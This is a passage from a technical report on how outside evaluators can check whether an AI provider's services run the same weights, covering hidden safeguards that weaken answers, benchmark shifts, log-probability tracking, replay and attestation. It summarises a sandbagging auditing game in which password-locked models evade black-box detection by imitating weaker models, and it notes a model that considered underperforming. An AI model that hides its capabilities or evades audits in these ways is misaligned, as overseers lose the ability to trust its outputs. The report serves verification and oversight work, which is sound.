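If a developer replaced b with b + αv in the weight file, the model would give the same answers, but its weights would have changed. So with steering, whether the claim is true can depend on where the developer stores αv, even if the model's behaviour is the same.

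With an adapter, the claim is true of the base model, because W doesn't change, but misleading about a service that answers flagged requests using W + BA. If the developer merged the adapter into the base model by saving W + BA as a single table, the claim would be false, even though the answers would stay the same apart from rounding. Some forms of PEFT retrain a few of the existing weights, such as b, instead of using an adapter. The service then needs a second version of those weights for flagged requests, and it is hard to call the two versions the same.

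With any of these methods, requests that don't trigger the safeguard still go to an unmodified model. A fingerprint of the base weight file would also match if the developer kept the extra numbers in a separate file.

### The odds of meeting a hidden safeguard by chance

A hidden safeguard gives the evaluator a mixture of normal and weakened answers, and the API doesn't mark the weakened ones the way it marks answers from another model in a visible fallback.

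If the safeguard acts on 0.03% of requests, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random requests is 1 − 0.9997ⁿ. This reaches 95% when n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9997, or about 10,000. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's estimate is a share of requests, but Anthropic gave it as a share of "traffic", which could also mean sessions or tokens.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator can sample from all of Anthropic's traffic, but in practice an evaluator has one account or a few. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, 999 organisations in 1,000 would never encounter the safeguard, however much they used Fable. An evaluator would need logs from about 3,000 randomly chosen organisations for a 95% chance of including an affected one. The safeguard would be far more common within the affected organisations. It would act on 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1%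 of all requests, and on 3% if they sent 1%.

Encountering the safeguard is also much easier than detecting it. Suppose that, on tasks with checkable answers, Fable normally passes 80% and the weakened version passes 50%. A random batch of 10,000 requests would contain about three affected ones, which would cause about one extra failure on average. That is too few to detect in a single batch, because the number of failures varies by about 40 from batch to batch anyway.

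The table shows how many answers an evaluator would need from each of two services, one with the safeguard and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Share of prompts that trigger the safeguard | Average pass rate with the safeguard | Answers needed from each service |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 79.99% | about 310 million |
| 10% | 77% | about 2,900 |
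| 50% | 65% | about 135 |
| 100% | 50% | about 36 |

At 500 tokens per answer and the June price of $50 per million output tokens, the top row would cost about $7.7 million per service and the bottom row about a dollar. Comparing whole answers does not make the random approach practical either, because the MMD shrinks with the square of the share of affected answers, in this case to less than a ten-millionth of its full value.

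### Targeted prompts and matched controls

An evaluator can get from the top of the table to the bottom by asking about the subjects that the safeguard covers. Anthropic named pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and accelerator chip design as examples. The evaluator could write several dozen tasks on each, with answers that a program can check.

Testers can find out which prompts set off the safeguard by running each prompt many times. A single bad answer is almost no evidence of a safeguard, because a model that normally passes 80% of the time still fails one attempt in five. If the trigger depends only on the text of the request, the safeguard should act on nearly every repeat of some prompts and hardly any repeats of others, so the pass rates would fall into two groups.

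A low score on these tasks might just mean that the model is bad at them. In Anthropic's own tests, for example, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.8 achieved an average speedup of 32.64 times, well below the 50.67 times of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In the transcripts, Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough. An outsider who saw only the scores could easily have suspected sabotage, since Fable's hidden safeguard covered the same subject.

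The hardware used for a test can also make comparisons misleading. Anthropic found that earlier runs of this test had used whatever processor was available. When it repeated them on a fixed processor, Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 59%, while Opus 4.5's hardly changed.

Matched control prompts deal with part of this problem. For a task about splitting the training of a language model across many chips, the control could be a task about splitting a weather simulation across the same chips, with the same bug hidden in the code. The evaluator gives both tasks to Fable and to a reference model without the safeguard, and calculates

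(Fable on target − Fable on control) − (reference on target − reference on control)

If the target tasks are simply harder, both models should do worse on them and the result should be near zero. A clearly negative result means Fable's performance drops more than the reference model's when the subject is AI development. With four groups of answers, the evaluator needs about 64 answers per group if every target prompt triggers the safeguard, or about 250 if half do.

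The best reference is Mythos, assuming it lacked the safeguard that Anthropic described as part of Fable 5. Any weakness in the shared weights, including the model's own reluctance, would then appear in both services. Anthropic noticed that even the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks. If the reference is another company's model, the evaluator can't tell whether a poor result from Fable comes from a hidden safeguard or from a gap in what Fable learned.

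Comparing the two services prompt by prompt makes the test more sensitive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has damaged it. The method counts b, the prompts that only the reference version passes, and c, the prompts that only the version under test passes. Prompts that both pass or both fail don't show which is better. If the two versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability 1/2. With 40 disagreements, chance would put 30 or more against Fable about once in 900 tries.

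Kübler and colleagues applied the test to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after storing some of its working values less precisely. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, yet the test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. They calculate that treating the two scores as independent typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. They also recommend dropping examples on which the two versions are unlikely to disagree. For Fable, this favours tasks of medium difficulty over ones the model always or never solves.

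The test can show that one service does worse, but not why. Kübler and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models' accuracy moved by up to 9% between set-ups that should have been equivalent. This could apply to Fable, which always reasons before answering. It helps to send target and control prompts at the same time, in random order.

Requests should also go straight to Anthropic's API. Many companies use gateways, programs that pass requests to several AI providers. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) reports that one gateway sent requests to a different provider after errors and still returned a success code. A customer using a faulty gateway could therefore blame Anthropic for an answer that came from another company's model. By 15 October 2026, the maintainers of such software had fixed seven of the 26 problems the researchers reported publicly.

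### When the trigger depends on who is asking

These methods fail if whether the safeguard activates depends on the customer as well as the request. If it never activates on the evaluator's account, running more prompts or repeating them will not reveal it.

Anthropic described the trigger in terms of requests and did not say that identity played any part, though its remarks about foreign adversaries make that conceivable. The concentration in under 0.1% of organisations doesn't show whether identity played a part, because few organisations build frontier models and a trigger based only on subject would be concentrated too. A trigger might also depend on context. A question about a data pipeline could look harmless alone but suspicious after three weeks of work on the same pretraining project.

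To test for this, an evaluator could recruit several organisations, including some AI developers, and have each send identical prompts in the same week. If only some accounts got worse answers to the target prompts, and their answers to the control prompts were no worse, that would suggest a trigger based on identity. Recruiting would be awkward because the organisations most likely to be affected are those using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic's terms prohibit this, so they could lose their access by volunteering.

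After the reversal, outsiders could send a question about pretraining pipelines and confirm from the notice that the visible fallback existed, but they could not rule out a remaining hidden safeguard. A careful test that found nothing would put an upper bound on how much a safeguard could be weakening answers to the tested prompts from the tested accounts. It would provide little evidence about the answers other users receive.

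### Experiments on detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, a related problem that has drawn more research, is when a model conceals what it can do, for instance to pass a test of dangerous capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest between two teams to see whether auditors could detect it. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI.

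The red team trained five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and with the password they had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test. The other three performed normally. The red team could also give any of the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing the passwords.

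In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones, largely because their odd behavior looked suspicious in the transcripts. In an easier practice game, black-box methods had mostly worked, though they still missed one sandbagging model.

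Black-box methods failed against models that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model's answers. These models make the mistakes a weaker model would make, so nothing in their transcripts looks deliberate. An adapter trained to imitate Opus on questions about AI development could in principle have the same effect on Fable.

White-box methods did better but were not reliable. The team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them in normal models.

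In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some normal models improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. They caution that the game involved few models and only one blue team, and that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that decide on their own to underperform.

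A hidden weakness is much easier to find with a way to switch it off. Anyone who had the password could verify the 10-point gap with 100 test questions. Access to Mythos would have been nearly as useful for finding Fable's hidden safeguard, so vetted customers were much better able to find that safeguard than the general public.

The red team trained the weakness into its models' weights, whereas Anthropic applied Fable's safeguard while the model was running. An auditor who received only the base weights would have found a model working at full strength, and probing or training it would not have revealed the safeguard.

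Crude versions of the safeguard might have been detectable. In its assessment of the model's welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress. The launched version did not increase those signs compared with the model without the safeguard, and customers never see the raw reasoning anyway.

A white-box auditor would do better to compare the live service with the base weights. The auditor sends a request through the service, records the log probability of each token in the answer, and recalculates those values from the base weights and the original request. Prompt modification, steering and adapters all change these numbers, so one affected answer could expose a substantial change once the auditor has allowed for rounding. If Anthropic returned log probabilities for both Fable and Mythos, a vetted customer could compare the two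 in much the same way. Either test has to include a request that triggers the safeguard, and Anthropic's own record of flagged requests is the surest place to find one.

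## Checking again after the developer changes its safeguards

A comparison of Fable and Mythos describes the two services only as they were on the days of the test. Anthropic can change a classifier overnight, and within a month of the June launch it had made a change that many customers noticed.

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested,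 including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

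Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests "during routine coding and debugging tasks". It did not state in the post that the weights were the same in July as in June. Its phrase "the same underlying model" compares Fable 5 with Mythos 5 at launch. It comes closest to promising unchanged weights in its developer documentation, which the Japanese article *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* quotes while examining complaints about Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes a model ID in its API as a "single, fixed model snapshot" and writes that it "does not update the weights or configuration" behind an existing ID. It reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, so it evidently uses "configuration" more narrowly than this report does. Anthropic could therefore make a classifier stricter without breaking these rules, but it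 could not put new weights behind the old ID.

### The scores before and after

Several benchmarks had June results for comparison. BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had collapsed and that only 3 of 12 tasks had reached Fable 5. Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, recorded almost no change. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives results for APEX-SWE, which covers software work, and APEX-Agents, which covers office work in professional services. APEX-SWE's Integration category covers building and connecting systems, and its Observability category covers diagnosing faults from logs and similar data.

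| Test | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeBench, debugging | 86.2 | 25.9 | −60.3 |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |
| Arena, blind votes | – | – | nearly flat |

The APEX-SWE percentages all match whole numbers of passes out of 300, as 100 tasks run three times each would give. Assuming the tests were run that way, the drop in Observability is about five standard errors if all the runs were independent and nearly three if the repeats added no information, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The drop in Integration is only half a standard error.

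### What BridgeBench's 25.9 can mean

The BridgeBench figures don't fit the simplest scoring rule. If nine of the twelve tasks scored zero and the other three were perfect, the plain average on a 100-point scale would be 25.0. To reach 25.9, the nine diverted tasks must have earned at least 1.2 points each on average. If Fable did as well on its three tasks as it had in June, they earned 5.8 each:

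(12 × 25.9 − 3 × 86.2) / 9 = 5.8

BridgeBench may give partial credit for work done before a block, or weight tasks unequally. It probably counted a diverted task as more or less a failure rather than scoring Opus 4.8's answer in the normal way, because a competent coding model should average far more than 5.8 points on debugging tasks. Anyone quoting the 25.9 should first get the scoring rule and the twelve separate scores.

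An earlier dispute gives another reason to ask for them. In April 2026 BridgeBench announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed" (deliberately weakened) because its accuracy on a hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. BeInCrypto reported that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft called the comparison "incredibly bad science" and pointed out that the first run used 6 tasks and the second 30. According to BlockPort's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* (2026), the score on the six tasks common to both runs fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and a single extra fabrication accounted for much of the reported decline. BridgeBench's headline figure for the first run, 83.3%, also differs from Calcraft's 87.6% for what should be the same six tasks, so its headline scores may not have been plain averages then either, although that was a different leaderboard.

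### Same model or changed model

Mercor's Observability result allows a better test of the classifier explanation, because Mercor had also measured Opus 4.8. In June, *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) reported that Fable 5 scored 26 points higher than Opus on Observability, which puts Opus at about 43.7%. If the July service was a mixture of Opus and an unchanged Fable, its score should fall between 43.7% and 69.7%, and its actual score of 50.3% does. Fallbacks alone would not easily explain a score well below Opus's.

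The same numbers imply that about 74% of Observability tasks (19.3 / 26) went to Opus, if Fable's lead over Opus was the same on the diverted tasks as on the others. BridgeBench's share for debugging was 9 of 12, or 75%. The close match is partly luck, since 9 of 12 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 43% to 95%, and the two benchmarks use different tasks. Still, one classifier that diverts roughly three-quarters of debugging work could produce both a 19-point loss on Mercor's benchmark, where the score would include Opus's answers, and a 60-point loss on BridgeBench, where it apparently would not.

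The flat results are also consistent with this explanation. On Integration, the same calculation gives a diverted share of about 14%, and APEX-Agents consists of work that a cyber classifier is unlikely to flag. Most Arena questions are unrelated to security. If 5% of Arena questions went to a model rated 50 points lower, Fable's rating would fall by about 2.5 points, which random variation in the votes could easily hide.

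A general decline in the model, such as from storing its weights less precisely, should have lowered all these scores somewhat. Targeted retraining could have lowered only the debugging scores. But if Fable had been retrained to decline debugging tasks, the refusals would have come from Fable itself, and BridgeBench reported that most tasks never reached Fable. Before anyone ran the tests, Anthropic had also named debugging as the area that would suffer. Together, these facts are strong evidence that a stricter classifier caused most of the losses.

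It is weaker evidence that nothing else changed. With one run for each of its 480 tasks, APEX-Agents could miss a real change of about six points in either direction, and Integration could miss one of about eight points. Mercor counts 243 of the 480 APEX-Agents tasks as solved, against 246 in June. That is 51%, so "solved" probably means at least once in several runs, which would make the six-point margin somewhat narrower. Fable also used 6% fewer tokens per run on APEX-Agents in July. Occasional handovers to Opus, a change in how much the model reasons, or chance could explain this.

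Mercor presumably has the data to go further and compare the June and July pass rates on only the Observability tasks where Fable never fell back in July.

### Tracking log probabilities

Benchmarks are an expensive way to watch for changes, and few people run them every week. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper check for services that return log probabilities. It sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

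These values wobble even when nothing has changed, because the service processes each request alongside other customers' requests and on varying hardware. The method therefore averages them over many requests. If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier period and b̄ᵢ the average in the later one, the distance over m tokens is

S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Suppose one token's average moves from −1.20 to −1.25 and another's from −2.00 to −1.90. Then S = (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075. The method uses the same random splits as the MMD test to judge whether S is more than noise.

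Checking a service every hour for a year costs about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. This pays for only one request an hour, and each comparison needs a batch of requests from before and after a change, so the check detects the change some hours after it happens.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a changed model produces a larger distance than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Log probability tracking reached 0.915 overall, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. Log probability tracking also reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example.

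Adapters were much harder for every method to detect. On a small Qwen model, 256 training steps with an adapter changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter that changes the weights only slightly also changes the reply to "x" only slightly, so even this very sensitive test could miss it.

For over four months, the researchers queried 189 live services from 10 providers every hour. They flagged a change only if the distance was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or 0.86 per service per year, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 services showed none. The researchers also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of them, Nebius, added that it makes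 changes regularly.

### When the service returns only text

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Anthropic's models return none. The researchers therefore look for "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first token.

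Border inputs are useful because of how temperature works. If the model's raw scores for two tokens differ by g, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature. With an exact tie, each token appears half the time at any temperature above zero. Now suppose that a slight change to the weights opens a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an evaluator would need over 600,000 answers from before and after to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it jumps to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough.

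The customer first sends many one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest available temperature, and keeps five that gave more than one answer. The customer then records 50 answers to each of the five as a reference. Every later check takes three new answers per prompt and compares how often each token appears with the reference. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three new answers will match by chance a quarter of the time. For five such prompts, this will happen on all of them at once in only about one in 1,000 checks, so a collapse to one answer on every prompt is a clear signal that something has changed.

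Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 across all the alterations and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, on open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The MMD test needed about 30 times the budget to come close to these results. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 live services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. Together AI's own log confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

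This method works without log probabilities, but it needs a low temperature and a visible first token. It failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning. Fable runs at a fixed temperature of 1.0 and always does hidden reasoning before answering, so neither of these methods, as published, works on it.

An outsider has to compare whole answers over time, which is less sensitive than tracking log probabilities but needs only text. Ten 50-token answers to each of 25 prompts cost about 50 cents at Fable 5.2's output price, not counting hidden reasoning. Anthropic could track log probabilities on both models at almost no cost, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers add this to their internal tests.

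### Why an alarm doesn't reveal the cause

All these methods detect changes in a model's output. New weights, a reworded system prompt, different chips or a software update can each cause such a change, and its size doesn't identify the cause. In one of the live cases, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had altered how it turns tokens into text.

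Faults can also look like deliberate changes. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In April 2026, the company acknowledged quality problems in Claude Code caused by a lower default effort level, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and a system prompt meant to shorten answers. None of these changed the model's weights, though customers could reasonably have suspected that they had.

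Both cheap methods, however, would probably miss a stricter classifier, because the letter "x" contains nothing for a classifier to flag. If Fable had returned log probabilities, steady values before 12 June and after 1 July would have been far better evidence that the model was unchanged than any benchmark. An evaluator therefore needs to test the model on prompts that never trigger a safeguard, and separately measure how often the safeguards act.

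| Answers to harmless prompts | Trigger rate | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No change large enough to detect |
| Same | Higher | A stricter classifier, as in July |
| Changed | Same | New weights, instructions, hardware or software |
| Changed | Changed | A new release, or several changes at once |

A customer with access to both models can narrow down the third row a little. If Fable and Mythos change on the same day and still match each other, the cause is something they share, and the change doesn't contradict the claim about them. If only one changes, the customer has found a difference that should be on Anthropic's list.

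### A monitoring routine

Fable 5 was public for only three days before the suspension. Anyone who hadn't saved results from those days had nothing to compare the July version with, because Anthropic no longer offered the June safeguards. Testers should therefore start the baseline on the first day of a release and save all prompts, full answers and the API's own records.

The prompts should fall into three fixed sets, with part of each kept private:

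1. About 25 harmless, open-ended prompts that have never drawn a refusal, with ten short answers to each every day. An evaluator can pool the answers over a week or two for a more sensitive test.
2. About 200 legitimate coding and debugging requests that come close to security work, sent once a week through the API without a fallback. With 200 requests each time, a rise in the trigger rate from 10% to 20% is detectable with 80% power.
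3. A set of tasks with checkable answers, run every month and after any alarm, and scored separately on the tasks that no safeguard touched.

The evaluator should also run all three after every announced change and every long outage. A weekly test at the usual 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a year, so it is better to use a stricter level, such as 0.1%, and immediately repeat any test that detects a change, before anyone announces it. The evaluator should compare new results with the original baseline as well as last week's results, because a change that Anthropic rolls out gradually might never be large enough to detect in any one week.

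For each request, the log should record the date, the route, the model that answered, the effort level, the refusal category, the token counts and the time taken. It should also include trigger rates by category, both per request and per task. Server errors need their own column because a benchmark could easily count them as wrong answers. Anthropic's status page listed raised error rates for Opus 4.8 on several days in mid-June. Comparing costs can also reveal changes that barely affect scores. When Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude models on tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, Fable 5 passed 57 of 63 runs and Fable 5.1 passed 58, but the total cost fell from $146 to $75.

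An evaluator who publishes a verdict on Fable and Mythos should state in advance what would end it:

- A new version ends all of it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 arrived on 1 September, as paddo records, and no test of the June pair says anything directly about their weights.
- A new or retrained classifier ends the trigger rates and every score that includes fallbacks. The finding that the two models match on harmless prompts can stand if a repeat test confirms it.
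- A new fallback model ends only the results for flagged requests.
- A confirmed shift on harmless prompts, in either service, suspends the finding that they match until someone has tested both again in the same week.
- A break in the record, such as the suspension in June, has the same effect, because nobody outside the company observed what changed in between.
- A verdict should also expire by itself, perhaps after 30 days without a new check. Anthropic replaced each of its first two pairs within three months, so a longer period could easily outlast the models it describes.

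## Proving which weights and settings produced an answer

Outside tests must be repeated because outputs are only indirect evidence of the weights and settings that produced them. A cooperating developer can supply direct evidence by publishing hashes of its weight files, letting a trusted machine replay real requests, running the model on hardware that signs a record of what it loaded, or attaching a cryptographic proof to an answer. These methods are listed roughly from simplest to strongest, and the last is still far too slow for everyday traffic.

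### Comparing hashes of the weight files

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, called a hash. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. If Anthropic published the hashes of the weight files behind Fable and Mythos, anyone could see whether the files match. Each hash would also commit Anthropic to that file, because changing the file later would change its hash. Publishing the hashes would reveal nothing useful about the weights, since nobody could guess a file that large.

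Identical weights can produce different hashes if two services store them in a different order or split them differently across machines. To avoid false alarms, the developer can convert both copies to one agreed format, hash each table of weights separately and then hash the list of hashes. This structure, a simple form of Merkle tree, also shows which tables differ.

Hashing takes very little compute and works for a model of any size. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes. But an outsider has to trust that the developer hashed the files its servers actually load. An adapter or a steering vector in a separate file would leave the hash unchanged. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a full record of a model must also cover the tokenizer, the decoding rules and the software version, and calls hashes of the weights "necessary and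 not sufficient".

### Why identical runs differ

Replaying a request can connect the weight file to a real answer from the live service. A trusted machine loads the weights with the published hash, runs the same input and checks whether it gets the same answer. The same weights can give different answers because language models normally pick tokens at random. Repeated runs can differ even when the software always takes the most likely token. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 such runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on one prompt produced 80 different answers.

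The cause is rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format, whose largest number is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the chip can't store −65,503 exactly and rounds it back to −65,504, so the 1 disappears. Different chips also add in different ways. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia chips and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

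A language model adds up thousands of products at every step. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together), and it can slightly change the result because of rounding. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

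### Replay with a shared random seed

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, removes the intended randomness and tolerates the rounding. Software that picks tokens at random uses a sequence of numbers calculated from a starting value, called the seed. If the live service and the trusted copy use the same seed, they should almost always pick the same token.

In the version that *DiFR* tests, the software adds seed-dependent noise gᵢ to the model's raw score ℓᵢ for each possible token, and picks the token with the highest total

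zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

where T is the temperature. The trusted copy calculates the same totals and subtracts the total of the token that the live service picked from the highest one. Suppose it gives "Lisbon" a raw score of 4.0 and "Porto" 3.5, and the seed gives noise of 0.2 and 0.9. At a temperature of 1, Porto wins by 4.4 to 4.2. If the live answer was Porto, the difference is zero. If it was Lisbon, the difference is 0.2, and the larger such differences are, the harder it is to blame them on rounding.

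In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the differences over 300 tokens was enough to detect a model stored at 4-bit precision with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect detection. Detecting a smaller change, 8-bit storage of the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On a 30-billion-parameter model, with runs from several types of chip counted as honest, the simple average couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

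The live service does no extra computing, but it must give the checker the seed and the sampling procedure. The software would need no seed at temperature zero, but Fable runs at a fixed temperature of 1.0. The replay also takes little computing, because the trusted copy can process a finished answer in one pass, often three to five times as fast as writing it. The check requires somebody trustworthy to hold the weights, so an ordinary customer can't run it on Fable.

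The experiments covered models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and changes to precision, temperature, seed and sampling, but not adapters or steering vectors. A light adapter, which is already hard to detect by comparing outputs, might change the scores by less than the tolerance for rounding. Detecting subtle changes also takes thousands of tokens, so the method can check them across a batch of answers but not in each answer individually.

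### Replay that matches every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed in June that a checker often doesn't need the tolerance. Using two common, unmodified software packages on Nvidia chips, Cankaya found that the rounding is repeatable if the checker knows five things:

- the exact type of chip
- the exact weights, in the precision that the service uses
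- how the service splits the model across chips
- the versions of all the software involved
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The other customers' texts in the batch made no difference in any experiment. The list covers only the calculation of the scores, so a checker also needs the seed and the sampling settings to reproduce the choice of tokens.

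With this record, the developer can't dismiss even a one-bit mismatch in a replay as noise. The live service can store a hash of some of the model's internal values from late in the calculation, such as those in the last layer at the final token. A light adapter or a weak steering vector would almost certainly change that hash even if every word of the answer stayed the same, which makes this check far more sensitive than any comparison of outputs.

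Kimi-K2-Thinking and one set-up of a small Qwen model were exceptions. They were impossible to reproduce because some software for weights stored as integers adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips.

The checker may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values compared in one attention block, where the model relates tokens to each other. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced large matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia chips, with a 100% success rate. Cankaya's program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Those models did give identical results when rerun on the same hardware.

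Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could replay 3,200 requests a day, at 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Imitating the chips' rounding would probably take at least ten times as many processors.

In either kind of replay, the outsider has to trust the machine that runs it. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a separate verification server, with its own isolated hardware and software, to check the traffic of the much larger fleet of servers. They designed it to catch thieves who hide stolen weights inside ordinary answers. For Fable and Mythos, it would let an auditor inspect one small system closely instead of all of Anthropic's servers.

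*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that checks answers by replaying requests exactly. Each request fixes the software, chip type, driver, sampling rules and seed in advance. If anyone disputes an answer, a committee reruns the request inside secure hardware and votes on whether the two outputs match byte for byte. If they don't, the operator loses a deposit. To check Mythos this way, the committee would need its weights, which Anthropic is unlikely to give to outsiders, even inside secure hardware.

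### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A customer can use this signed hash, called an attestation, to check which software is running.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) explains how to extend this to secret weights. The server software is open source, so anyone can read it and confirm that it hashes whatever weights it loads. The attestation covers both the software and that hash. *KNOX* (2026) also connects the weights to individual answers, by signing a record that a particular output came from a particular input and weights with a particular hash.

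If Fable and Mythos both ran this way and reported the same hash, an outsider would know that both services had loaded the same file, which comparing hashes alone can't establish. The approach works only if someone can read the server software. If Anthropic keeps the software secret, the attestation proves only that the same unknown program is running, and that program could contain a steering vector. An auditor would then have to review the code in confidence and publish its hash.

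According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, a customer also has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip resists attacks that extract secrets through side effects such as timing. Song adds that this kind of attestation requires particular models of graphics chip and doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. That could matter here because Google and Amazon both offer Fable on their clouds.

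Cai and colleagues note that secure hardware slows a model down far less than cryptographic proof does, though the developer has to adopt it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on secure processors and graphics chips, and found that the processors could be cheaper.

### Cryptographic proof

With a cryptographic proof, the customer doesn't need to trust the chip maker or a replay machine. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it then produces a proof that a model with those weights generated the answer from the given input. The customer can check the proof with a small program, without seeing the weights. Some systems are also zero-knowledge, meaning the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

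In September 2026, Lim and Yong ran such a system on Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Registering the model, which the developer would have to do only once, took 5.4 hours. One inference, with room for just eight tokens, took 13.9 hours. All but 21 minutes of that was spent running the model in a slow integer form that the proof system can handle. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

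This proof covered only part of the calculation. Lim and Yong divided the model into 163 chunks and committed to the values passing between them, but proved only five chunks: the first, the last and three picked at random from the 161 in between. If one of those 161 were wrong, the sample would have a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits.

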